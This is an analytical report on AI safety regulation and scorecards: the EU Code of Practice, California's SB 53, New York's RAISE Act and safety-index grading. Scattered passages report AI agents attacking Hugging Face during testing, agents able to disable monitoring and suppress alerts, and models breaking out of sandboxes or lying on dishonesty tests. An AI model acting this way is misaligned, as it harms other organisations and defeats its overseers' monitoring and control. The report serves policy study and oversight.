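Perplexity is hard to compare between companies, however, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged. One reason is that companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give the same overall probability to a passage, but one company divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250. If the first model's perplexity is 10, the second's is 10^0.8, or about 6.3, although neither predicts the passage better. A common standard could correct for this by dividing the passage's log probability by the number of characters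 instead of the number of tokens.

Pachocki also concedes that perplexity misses gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning, a weakness it shares with training-compute thresholds. This problem is harder to fix than the other one he acknowledges. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the figures OpenAI published come from its own internal code, and outsiders can't verify them. OpenAI also didn't say who would enforce the limits.

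OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common rules. Anthropic announced its own delay the same day, though no threshold had triggered it. It postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. It also promised that after training a model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using that model for research to make later models more capable. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the delay proactive and said no security incident had prompted it.

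## Required safety documents under the EU Code of Practice and California's SB 53

OpenAI wrote its Preparedness Framework before any law specified what it had to include. The EU and California now expect the largest developers to write such policies, report on new models and tell officials about serious incidents. An auditor can treat both sets of rules as checklists, but developers still choose most of the safety limits in the documents.

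### The EU Code's ten commitments

The EU's AI Act sets broad duties for developers of models with systemic risk. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission released on July 10, 2025, breaks those duties into steps. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the Code's Safety and Security chapter the clearest statement yet of how the EU expects developers to test and secure these models. Signing is voluntary, and developers may show compliance with the Act in other ways. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*.

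The table condenses the ten commitments from the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the chapter in full.

| Commitment | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| 1. Framework | Write a safety framework, follow it and review it at least every 12 months |
| 2. Risk identification | Assess four named risks, look for others and write scenarios for each |
| 3. Risk analysis | Test the model, estimate how likely and severe the harm is, and monitor the model after release |
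| 4. Risk acceptance | Set criteria for acceptable risk and proceed only if the model meets them |
| 5. Safety measures | Use safeguards that hold up against attacks such as jailbreaks |
| 6. Security | State which attackers the company must withstand, and protect the model accordingly |
| 7. Model report | Explain to the EU's AI Office why the model's risks are acceptable |
| 8. Responsibility | Say who oversees risk, and give them staff, money and computing power |
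| 9. Serious incidents | Track, investigate and report them |
| 10. Records | Keep documentation for at least 10 years and publish summaries where necessary |

The four named risks are loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A developer that signs the Code can't leave any of these out of its own framework, as most companies had done with manipulation.

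The chapter requires evaluators to draw out at least as much of a model's ability as the relevant attackers could. They must also have enough time, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. Independent evaluators must test the model too, unless it is no riskier than one already assessed or the company searched early and found nobody qualified. An auditor can check the 20 days against a calendar, but it takes an expert to judge whether the evaluators worked as hard as a skilled attacker would.

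### Risk tiers and safety margins

For each named risk, the developer must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. It must also describe the safeguards that each tier requires and estimate when a model will reach the next tier. When the developer decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must add a safety margin for problems such as weak elicitation, later improvements to the model and safeguards that fail.

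The Code does not give a number for any tier or margin. Suppose two developers both set a tier at 60% on the same test of hacking skill. The first thinks better elicitation could add 8 points and later improvements another 5, so it treats any model scoring 47% or more as having reached the tier. The other allows a margin of only 3 points, so it does the same from 57%. A model that scores 50% would get stronger safeguards from the first developer but not from the second, although both had defined a measurable tier and a margin.

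There are good reasons to leave the numbers out of the Code. Models have saturated many tests within months, and a regulator's pass mark could become meaningless before officials replaced it. Developers must also justify their choices to the AI Office, so the company with the 3-point margin would have to explain why 3 was enough. But this requirement only helps if the office has people who can challenge the explanation. In a statement published with the chapter, the experts who led its drafting urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff.

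### The model report

The developer makes its case in the model report, which it must normally submit by the time it releases the model. Among other things, the report must contain

- a detailed justification for accepting the risks, including the safety margins
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- the results of all relevant tests, with an account of how evaluators ran and scored them
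- at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test
- any available reports from independent evaluators.

The conditions may be the most useful item, because they commit the company to its own reasoning in advance. For example, a developer that relies on stopping an escaped agent within an hour should list as a condition that a model can break into an outside system in less time. If a later test finds such a model, the developer has to update its report.

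Random samples make it harder for a company to show only flattering results, but five is very few. If a model cheated in 10% of its attempts at a test, five random samples would miss the cheating 0.9^5 ≈ 59% of the time. The AI Office has the right to ask for more, and would need 29 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

The public sees much less than the AI Office because developers need only publish summaries, and only to the extent needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. The Code therefore does not guarantee that outsiders can check a result against a limit, which they could do for Grok Code Fast 1.

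### What California requires

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. The statute, which AGORA reproduces, requires a large developer to publish a framework describing its approach to ten matters: existing standards, capability thresholds, safeguards, reviews before release or extensive internal use, outside assessors, updates to the framework, security for unreleased model weights, incidents, internal governance, and risks from internal use of its models.

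Under SB 53, a developer's description of its approach can be brief. It must cover the developer's use of outside assessors, for example, but the law does not set a minimum number of assessors or specify what access they should have. The developer must review its framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

Each new frontier model also needs a transparency report, which can be part of a system card. Any frontier developer must give basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under their framework. They may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can.

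California's law also covers models that a company uses only internally, which matters because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. The public cannot obtain them under the state's public records law.

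### Incident deadlines and the differences in New York

New York's RAISE Act is structured much like SB 53 but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by Pozza, Scott and White, lists this deadline among the Act's marked differences from California's law. The Act also gives a new office in the Department of Financial Services the power to make rules.

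| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to report | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

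The EU deadlines come from the Code and the penalties from the AI Act. New York's 2026 amendment cut the original penalties of $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final law, unlike earlier drafts, does not require third-party audits or protect whistleblowers. Private citizens cannot sue under it, according to IRMI.

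California's maximum penalty is small for the companies concerned. A large developer has at least $500 million in annual revenue, so a single violation would cost it at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. Bad publicity or a lawsuit might well cost it more.

The deadlines also don't test how quickly a company notices a problem, so a company with poor monitoring can meet all of them. Under the Code, they run from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. OpenAI's agents began attacking Hugging Face on July 11, but OpenAI didn't find out until July 20 that they were probably responsible. The five-day limit for a serious breach would have run from July 20, so a report on July 25, two weeks after the attack began, would have been on time.

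### More than 50 people or $1 billion

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

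Because the threshold applies to one incident at a time, many smaller harms never reach it. If criminals used a model in 10,000 separate thefts of $200,000 each, the victims would lose $2 billion, but no single theft would come near $1 billion. A model could also contribute to one death every day, or 365 a year, without reaching the threshold. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that at least eight states have sued OpenAI over harms spread across many incidents, including claims that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to hurt themselves. Under the EU Code, by contrast, a single death can be a serious incident.

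The definition also leaves out some large harms. If a criminal closely directed a model through a cyberattack on a hospital system and 60 patients died, the clause on cyberattacks seems not to apply, because a human supervised the attack. The definition covers mass manipulation only if it involves one of the three listed kinds of conduct.

A narrow definition makes some sense for a specialised law, because courts and the police can deal with individual thefts, but compensation after an epidemic would be of little use. Under a broader one, officials would also have trouble finding the most serious warnings among thousands of minor reports. However, the narrow definition means that a company's SB 53 documents can be complete and accurate without describing how safe its models are overall.

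An auditor also cannot simply measure whether a model is above the threshold, because the figures describe the size of a possible disaster and the statute does not say how likely the disaster must be to count as "material". A 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people means 10 expected deaths a year. One developer could reasonably treat that as a material risk, and another might dismiss it as remote.

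SB 53's duty to report incidents is narrower still. Three of the law's four types of "critical safety incident" require that someone has already been hurt or a catastrophe has happened. If someone stole the weights of a dangerous model, the developer would not have to report the theft under this rule until it led to death or injury. The EU Code treats such a theft as a cybersecurity breach, which must be reported within five days.

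The remaining type covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside tests designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. It is debatable whether the Hugging Face attack qualifies. A stronger candidate is OpenAI's October disclosure, which the Associated Press also mentions, that agents in internal use could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

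### Following a weak policy

Under SB 53, California can penalise a large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a materially false or misleading statement about its risks or compliance, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. The state cannot use this law to penalise a developer for having a framework that is too weak or for releasing a dangerous model that its framework allows.

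Requiring developers to keep their own safety promises gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose one company promises to stop development if a model escapes from a test environment, and another promises to "consider appropriate measures". If both have an escape, hold a meeting and continue development, only the first has broken the law. The rule does make it harder to weaken a promise quietly, since the company has to publish and justify the change.

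xAI's limit on dishonesty illustrates how this works. When Grok Code Fast 1 exceeded the limit in August 2025, SB 53 was still only a bill. From January 2026, a similar release could have cost xAI up to $1 million, though the company might have relied on its exception for models whose benefits outweighed a bad test result. In June it removed the limit. There is no public evidence that legal risk was the reason, but removing the number also removed that risk.

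Even a broken promise may go unnoticed. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement relies on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group campaigns for stronger rules, but the statute's text supports it on this point. SB 53 protects whistleblowers and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel, but it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. Other employees who noticed a broken promise would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

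On paper, the EU Code requires more than SB 53. At least once a year, a developer must review both whether it followed its framework and whether the framework is adequate for the risks. But the developer does the review itself and judges its models against criteria it chose. An outside check on adequacy depends on the AI Office, or on independent auditors where a law requires them.

### Enforcement and disputes up to December 2026

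The Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* lists powers to request information, access models and recall them, and adds that developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. Information requests work well with the Code because signatories must keep the records officials are likely to want, including detailed test results and the reasons for key decisions. But the AI Act protects the confidentiality of what companies send, so a request could reveal a serious weakness, and even lead a developer to fix it, without the public finding out.

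In California, the first prominent allegation of a breach came within weeks. Fortune reported in February 2026 that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that OpenAI was treating the model as High but had not put in place the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required for large-scale internal use. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said that its framework's wording was ambiguous, that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also act alone for long periods, and that its tests had not shown GPT-5.3-Codex could do so.

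In this case, whether the company had kept its own promise depended on how to read a sentence it had written, although this should be the easy part of an audit. Reading ambiguity in the developer's favour would let companies use vague wording as a defence, while reading it against them would give them a reason to write more precisely or promise less.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack brings one claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law and another for public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Neither is a direct claim under SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*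 (2026).

These older laws may suit the case better than SB 53, which does not forbid a company to test a dangerous model in an insecure sandbox unless the company's own framework rules that out. In the nuisance claim, the state challenges the unsafe testing itself, arguing that its potential harm outweighs its social value. The state also wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Those remedies could matter far more than the fines the state is seeking, which are $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 or so alleged incidents once, the fines would total about $200,000 per defendant.

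OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. He cited the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and its stronger safeguards. The state's count of 80 incidents came from OpenAI and covers losses of control during testing, not confirmed cyberattacks. No court had ruled on the claims when IBTimes UK reported on them.

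Safety documents could still matter in such cases. The state alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing. A detailed public promise is easier to compare with a company's records than a general assurance is.

### xAI's borrowed wording

Developers have also responded by copying the rules into their frameworks. In August 2025, before SB 53 became law, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) focused on requests that risked more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. On December 30, two days before the law took effect, xAI replaced it with the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025). In a footnote, xAI quoted California's definition of catastrophic risk, with its threshold of 50 people, and it stated that the framework complied with the law.

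The new definition was stricter, partly because it also counted serious injuries and loss of control, but both of xAI's release criteria stayed the same. xAI had never explained how an answer rate or a dishonesty rate related to a number of deaths, so it could halve the number of deaths in the definition without changing the results a model needed for release.

The June 2026 version follows the EU Code much more closely. For research that does not depend on a particular model, the Code suggests web searches, literature reviews, market analyses, reviews of training data, incident databases, forecasts, expert interviews and public consultations. The *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) lists the same methods in the same order. The two lists of tests also match, including the closing words "human uplift studies, model organisms, simulations, and/or proxy evaluations for classified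 materials". The Code offers these tests as examples, and xAI wrote that its evaluations "may include" them, so xAI did not commit to any particular test.

xAI acknowledged the Code in footnotes, and there is nothing improper about using a regulator's language. A company that has signed the Code has good reason to do so. Shared terms make it easier for officials to compare companies, and lawyers often prefer wording that a regulator has already approved. Copying can also improve a policy. Following the Code, xAI added harmful manipulation, which it had not treated as a major risk category in December.

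But the matching text does not show that xAI ran the tests, or that anything changed inside the company. The June framework has separate passages on how xAI addresses weapons, loss of control and cyberattacks, but none on manipulation. It also mentions risk tiers without defining them, although the Code requires developers to describe and justify theirs. These omissions don't prove a breach, because xAI may have given the AI Office a fuller version than it published.

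Anyone can produce text of this kind with little effort. METR has released a public-domain sample framework for an imaginary developer, based mainly on a draft of the Code, in English, French and Chinese. It is useful for drafting, though METR warns that nobody has reviewed it for legal compliance. A company with no safety programme could put its own name on the sample and appear to have most of the required policies.

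Details that a template could not supply are better evidence of real work. In its December framework, xAI listed specific steps in making a biological or chemical weapon where its filters should block help, and named four organisations that helped identify them. The June framework mentions "bottlenecks" in general but omits that list. An auditor would learn more from the company's dated test results, its written scenarios and any release it delayed because of them.

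### Surgical checklists before and after a mandate

Medicine offers better evidence on whether checklists change outcomes, because hospitals can count deaths. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, Haynes and colleagues (2009) followed 3,733 surgical patients before a 19-item checklist was introduced and 3,955 afterwards, at eight hospitals in eight cities around the world. Surgical teams used the checklist to confirm, for example, the patient's identity and the site of the operation. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications from 11.0% to 7.0%.

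Ontario then made hospitals report publicly on their use of surgical checklists from July 2010. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared 109,341 procedures in the three months before adoption with 106,370 in the three months after, across 101 hospitals. Adjusted mortality within 30 days of surgery went from 0.71% to 0.65%, and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant, although hospitals reported very high compliance.

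If deaths in Ontario had fallen by the same proportion as in the eight hospitals, the rate would have dropped to about 0.38%. The 95% interval for the change in the odds of death ran from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase, which rules out an effect that large but is consistent with a modest benefit. In an editorial published with the Ontario study, the patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape argued that the likely explanation was that many teams had not really used the checklist. Compliance figures would not show this, because a nurse can tick every box without the team stopping to talk.

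Both studies compared periods before and after adoption without a separate control group, so they do not separate the effect of the mandate from that of any other changes. The eight hospitals had agreed to take part and knew researchers were watching. Ontario's hospitals started with a lower death rate, which left less room for improvement, and three months may have been too short for new habits to form.

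The comparison with AI has limits. A surgical team uses its checklist minutes before an operation to catch specific mistakes that doctors already understand, while a safety framework guides decisions over months about dangers that nobody has fully described. The Ontario researchers also had hundreds of deaths to count in each period, and regulators hope never to see one AI catastrophe. Regulators could instead track more frequent events, such as agents leaving their sandboxes, and measure how long developers take to detect them without relying on the companies' compliance reports.

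## Scorecards that grade developers' published safety practices

Several outside groups grade developers' safety frameworks using what the companies publish. Neither California nor the EU publishes such grades. The grades let anyone see which developer ranks highest, but a good grade may reflect careful work, detailed promises or just a willingness to answer questions.

### Three designs

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the fourth edition of a report card that covers topics from capability tests to whistleblowing. A panel of experts reads a file of evidence on each company and gives the company letter grades.

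The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which began at Stanford University, measures only what companies disclose. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), checks for 100 kinds of information about each company's main model, such as the sources of its training data.

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, rates the commitments in safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored each framework against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each framework receives 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion, and a commitment worded "we may consider" scores lower than one worded "we will".

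| | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Transparency Index, December 2025 | SaferAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 9 | 13 | 12 |
| Items | 37 indicators in six domains | 100 yes-or-no indicators | 65 criteria in four dimensions |
| Evidence | Public documents, news, benchmarks and a company survey | Reports from seven companies, and the team's own research on six | Safety frameworks only |
| Graders | Seven outside experts | The index's own team | SaferAI's researchers |
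| Weights | Experts choose within a domain; domains count equally | One point each | Fixed by SaferAI; dimensions count equally |
| Highest score | Anthropic, 2.66 out of 4.3 | IBM, 95 out of 100 | Anthropic, 34% |
| Lowest score | Mistral, 0.33 | xAI and Midjourney, 14 | Cohere, 8% |

SaferAI updated its online ratings in July 2026. The 2025 scores cover older policies, including Anthropic's May 2025 framework, so they are a baseline rather than a current ranking.

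### Yes-or-no items or graded judgement

One of the Transparency Index's 100 indicators is "Are risk thresholds disclosed?" A grader has to find the thresholds and decide whether the company has described them well enough. Two graders will often agree, but their answer does not show whether the thresholds are any good. xAI's limit on lying, for example, had weaknesses but was still a disclosed threshold.

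GovAI's rubric takes the opposite approach. Alaga and colleagues (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, proposed seven criteria, each graded from A to F:

- credibility and robustness, which concern whether the framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it
- feasibility, compliance and empowerment, which concern whether the company will follow it
- transparency and external scrutiny, which concern whether outsiders can check.

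To grade credibility, an expert asks whether there is a clear causal chain from the thresholds and tests to lower risk, what evidence supports it, and whether other experts believe it. These questions are much closer to what the public wants to know, but they are harder to answer consistently. Alaga and colleagues warn that few people have the expertise, that graders may struggle to tell the middle grades apart, and that scores will depend on personal judgement.

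One proposal is to survey more than 20 experts if possible, or to run a Delphi study, in which experts grade separately, discuss anonymous summaries of one another's reasons, and then grade again. Discussion can correct mistakes, but it can also lead people to follow the most prominent expert in the group. The AI Safety Index works like a small survey. SaferAI combines a detailed checklist for each criterion with a judgement about how fully the framework meets it.

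### One indicator from evidence to grade

The AI Safety Index's "risk treatment" indicator covers a company's security, its safeguards on released models and its monitoring. For the December 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute prepared a sheet for reviewers that set each company's policy beside the matching parts of the EU Code of Practice.

According to Anthropic's entry, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had ASL-3 safeguards. The company's standard for deploying such models required, among other things, several layers of defence, testing by people trying to break them, monitoring and rapid fixes. Anthropic described these measures as broad outcomes, without measurable procedures, according to the sheet.

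Reviewers gave Anthropic a C+ for safety frameworks, a domain that combines risk treatment with three other indicators. The index has no separate grades for the indicators, so readers can't tell whether risk treatment raised or lowered the C+. SaferAI publishes separate scores, and its 41% for Anthropic's risk treatment was the highest score among the 12 companies.

Neither result could show whether the safeguards were running everywhere. The framework required monitoring, but a reader could not tell from it that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off in contractors' chats for 11 months.

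By July 2026 Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks had risen to B-, although the company had dropped its commitment to pause. One reviewer wrote that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel also judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed and gave the company credit for its outside reviews of risk reports. Both opinions are reasonable, but the letter grade shows only an improvement.

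### How weights can reverse a ranking

In an invented example, company A scores 70 for safeguards and 40 for disclosure, while company B scores 50 and 70. If safeguards have weight w and disclosure has weight 1 − w, the totals are

A = 70w + 40(1 − w) = 40 + 30w

B = 50w + 70(1 − w) = 70 − 20w.

With equal weights, B beats A by 60 to 55. If safeguards count for 70% of the total, A wins by 61 to 56. The order changes when safeguards count for 60%, and a sensible person could choose a weight above or below that.

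A scorecard's ranking can depend on how it weights its domains. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave xAI an overall score of 1.17 and Meta 1.10. But in current harms, a domain based on safety benchmarks and safeguards such as watermarks, xAI got an F and Meta got a D+. If that domain had counted double, Meta would have ranked above xAI.

Even when every item is worth one point, the choice of items gives some topics more weight than others. The Transparency Index has nine indicators about computing resources and only one about risk thresholds. A company gets as much credit for publishing how much water it used in training as for publishing the level of risk at which it would act.

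Alaga and colleagues advise against a single overall grade because high scores on some criteria can mask very low scores on others. On a four-point scale, a framework with an F for both credibility and robustness and an A for the other five criteria would average 20 ÷ 7 ≈ 2.9, close to a B, despite giving no good reason to think it would reduce risk. If graders want a total, Alaga and colleagues suggest multiplying the scores for effectiveness, adherence and assurance, so that a very low score in any one sharply lowers the total. Their example formula gives each category a weight, but these weights would not affect the ranking, since doubling the weight on effectiveness would double every framework's total. To make effectiveness count for more, graders would have to raise its score to a higher power.

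### Scores that fell when the method changed

The average score in the Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. Wan and colleagues conclude that progress on transparency has deteriorated. They may be right, but part of the fall could come from changes to the index. They rewrote the indicators for 2025, possibly making them harder to meet, and added companies, including xAI, which tied for last place.

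The evidence also changed. In 2024 the index required each company to submit a report on itself. In 2025 six companies did not submit one, so the team searched for the information instead. The score of one of the six, Mistral, fell by 37 points. Missing reports cannot explain every drop, though, because Meta submitted one and its score still fell by 29 points.

Some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. To find out how common this was, researchers could score the 2024 reports against the 2025 indicators. Any remaining fall in scores would then be due to companies disclosing less.

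SaferAI's ratings from October 2024 and 2025 are also not directly comparable, because in between SaferAI stopped counting system cards and research papers and began to judge frameworks alone. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both scored lower in 2025. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, said that Google did some good safety research but made few solid commitments in its policies. A company like that could lose points under the new method without changing anything it did.

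The AI Safety Index has kept its indicators mostly stable. In 2026 it added two, on serious incidents and military use. Two reviewers also left its panel and one joined.

| Company | AI Safety Index, December 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | SaferAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | 20% |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | 21% |
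| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | 16% |

Small changes in the index mean little. If a new reviewer replaces one of the four grading a domain and grades a full letter lower, the domain average falls by 0.25 and the overall score by about 0.04, which is more than OpenAI's decline of 0.03. That decline lowered OpenAI from C+ to C in the index's table, although the accompanying text still gives it a C+.

The letter grades in the table appear to be rounded down. If the institute had rounded to the nearest grade, OpenAI would have kept its C+ and xAI's 0.65 would have been a D- instead of an F. Meta's rise and xAI's fall are large enough to take more seriously, though both also reflect how much the companies cooperated.

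### How developers responded

Five of the nine companies answered the Future of Life Institute's survey for the 2026 edition. Meta took part after not answering the previous one, while xAI failed to respond for the first time. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral also didn't answer. Completing the survey is one of the index's indicators, so xAI's failure to respond could lower its score directly as well as leave reviewers with less evidence.

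The 2024 Transparency Index offers the clearest sign that scorecards can change behaviour. In reports written for the index, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Three of them, AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, earned roughly half their points from this new information. Some companies also set up internal processes to prepare the reports.

This improved disclosure, which is the index's purpose, but did not necessarily improve practice. For example, several companies clarified that they did not use human labour to create training data, and they could gain credit for saying so without changing how they trained their models.

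Changes in practice are harder to trace to a scorecard. In the December 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic had shared details of its whistleblowing policy and promised to publish it soon. By July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both published theirs. The institute's survey includes 16 questions about whistleblowing, so it may have contributed to the publication of these policies, but California's SB 53 had also begun to require protections for whistleblowers.

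Companies can also dispute their scores. For the first Transparency Index, the researchers sent companies their draft scores to rebut, and for the second they discussed disclosures with company staff for months. These exchanges correct mistakes, but they also help companies that can spare staff to argue. In 2025, companies that prepared their own reports and engaged more with the researchers scored considerably higher, and Wan and colleagues accept that a company's effort has a large effect on its score.

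Advice from a grader may also affect a developer's score. SaferAI helped write the safety framework of G42, the Abu Dhabi company, and then ranked it third of 12. SaferAI disclosed this, and the score may well be fair, since the framework includes commitments such as yearly external audits. But the score measures only G42's commitments, and later evidence is needed to show whether G42 keeps them.

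### Agreement between graders

Outsiders cannot measure how far the AI Safety Index's reviewers agree, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. The reviewers' published comments suggest some differences. In judging the governance of companies that disclose very little, some reviewers found almost nothing to evaluate, while others noted that there were no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers. Reviewers could therefore disagree about whether a lack of information is a failure or mildly reassuring.

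One SaferAI researcher scored three of the four dimensions and another scored the fourth. Two more then reviewed all the scores, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. This review makes the scores more consistent, but it doesn't show how closely a separate team's scores would match. SaferAI publishes its reasons and quotations for all 780 scores, so a critic can challenge any of them. The AI Safety Index publishes its evidence but only some of its reviewers' reasoning.

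Graders usually agree more often on yes-or-no items than on items with more possible scores, partly by chance. If two graders each said yes to a random 40% of items, they would agree on about 52% (0.4² + 0.6²). A high rate of agreement therefore needs to be compared with the rate that guessing would produce.

### Agreement between scorecards

For the five companies in the table, the rank correlation between two scorecards is

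ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ [n(n² − 1)],

where d is the difference between a company's two ranks and n is the number of companies. A value of 1 means that the order is identical. SaferAI's ratings have a correlation of 0.7 with the December index and 0.9 with the July one.

With only five companies, random rankings would reach values of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. The scorecards are also not independent, because the AI Safety Index takes the indicators for its safety-frameworks domain from SaferAI and uses SaferAI's evidence. The institute's own panel assigns the grades, but some of the agreement still comes from this shared material.

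The biggest disagreements between scorecards come from differences in what they measure. SaferAI gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, which also considers research and other practices, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework has more explicit commitments on modelling risks and monitoring released models, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary".

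Percentages from different scorecards are not comparable. An early scorecard from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence gave Google DeepMind 75%, even though the company had not yet published its policy on scaling up models responsibly. SaferAI later gave the company 20%, when it had a framework in place. The two groups set very different standards, so the lower score does not necessarily mean that the company's safety work declined.

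The Transparency Index differs most from the other scorecards. It ranked OpenAI below Google and Amazon in 2025, while SaferAI scored OpenAI well above both. IBM's score of 95 means that it told the public a great deal about how it built its model. The score is valid for that purpose, but an auditor would be wrong to treat it as a safety score.

### Scores and incidents

There is no good evidence yet that developers with higher scores have fewer or less serious incidents. Stelling and colleagues explicitly assume that better frameworks go with lower risk. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two highest-ranked companies in both safety scorecards, disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

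The scorecards may still rank companies in the right order. Both companies test very capable models on a large scale, which creates more chances for something to go wrong, and they may look harder for problems. To compare the totals, researchers would need to know how many risky tests each company ran and how well it monitored them.

The new indicator for serious incidents makes the AI Safety Index more relevant to actual harm, but it also makes it harder to test whether the index predicts incidents, because past incidents can now lower a company's grade. Researchers would have to leave out that indicator and compare each edition's grades only with later incidents.

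### The case for public comparison

Supporters argue that scorecards create pressure where the law does not. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) wrote *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* to encourage companies to share more by showing where they fell short. Alaga and colleagues hope that companies will compete to be seen as the most responsible, in a "race to the top".

SaferAI's results support part of this argument. A framework that combined the best provision any company had adopted on each criterion would score 51%, almost three times the median of 18%. A company will find it harder to call a commitment impractical when a competitor has already made it. Still, a commitment that suits one company may not suit another, and the competitor may not have tested its commitment yet.

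Scorecards also seem to put more pressure on developers near the bottom of a ranking than on those near the top. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the Transparency Index all finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little to gain from a very high one.

Comparing companies also did not stop them from weakening their promises together. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. Rankings cannot reveal this, because the order stays the same if every company weakens its pledges equally. The institute tries to avoid this problem by grading against absolute standards, but Anthropic's overall score hardly changed.

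The index's written findings were clearer than its grades. The institute found that companies had published fuller frameworks, but that these "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits, and clear decision authority". It urged Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with numbers tied to risk. The tie to risk matters because a company can have numbers without it. xAI still had numerical thresholds when the index collected its evidence, but they were only loosely connected to the danger, and the panel objected that nothing linked a breach to a decision about release.

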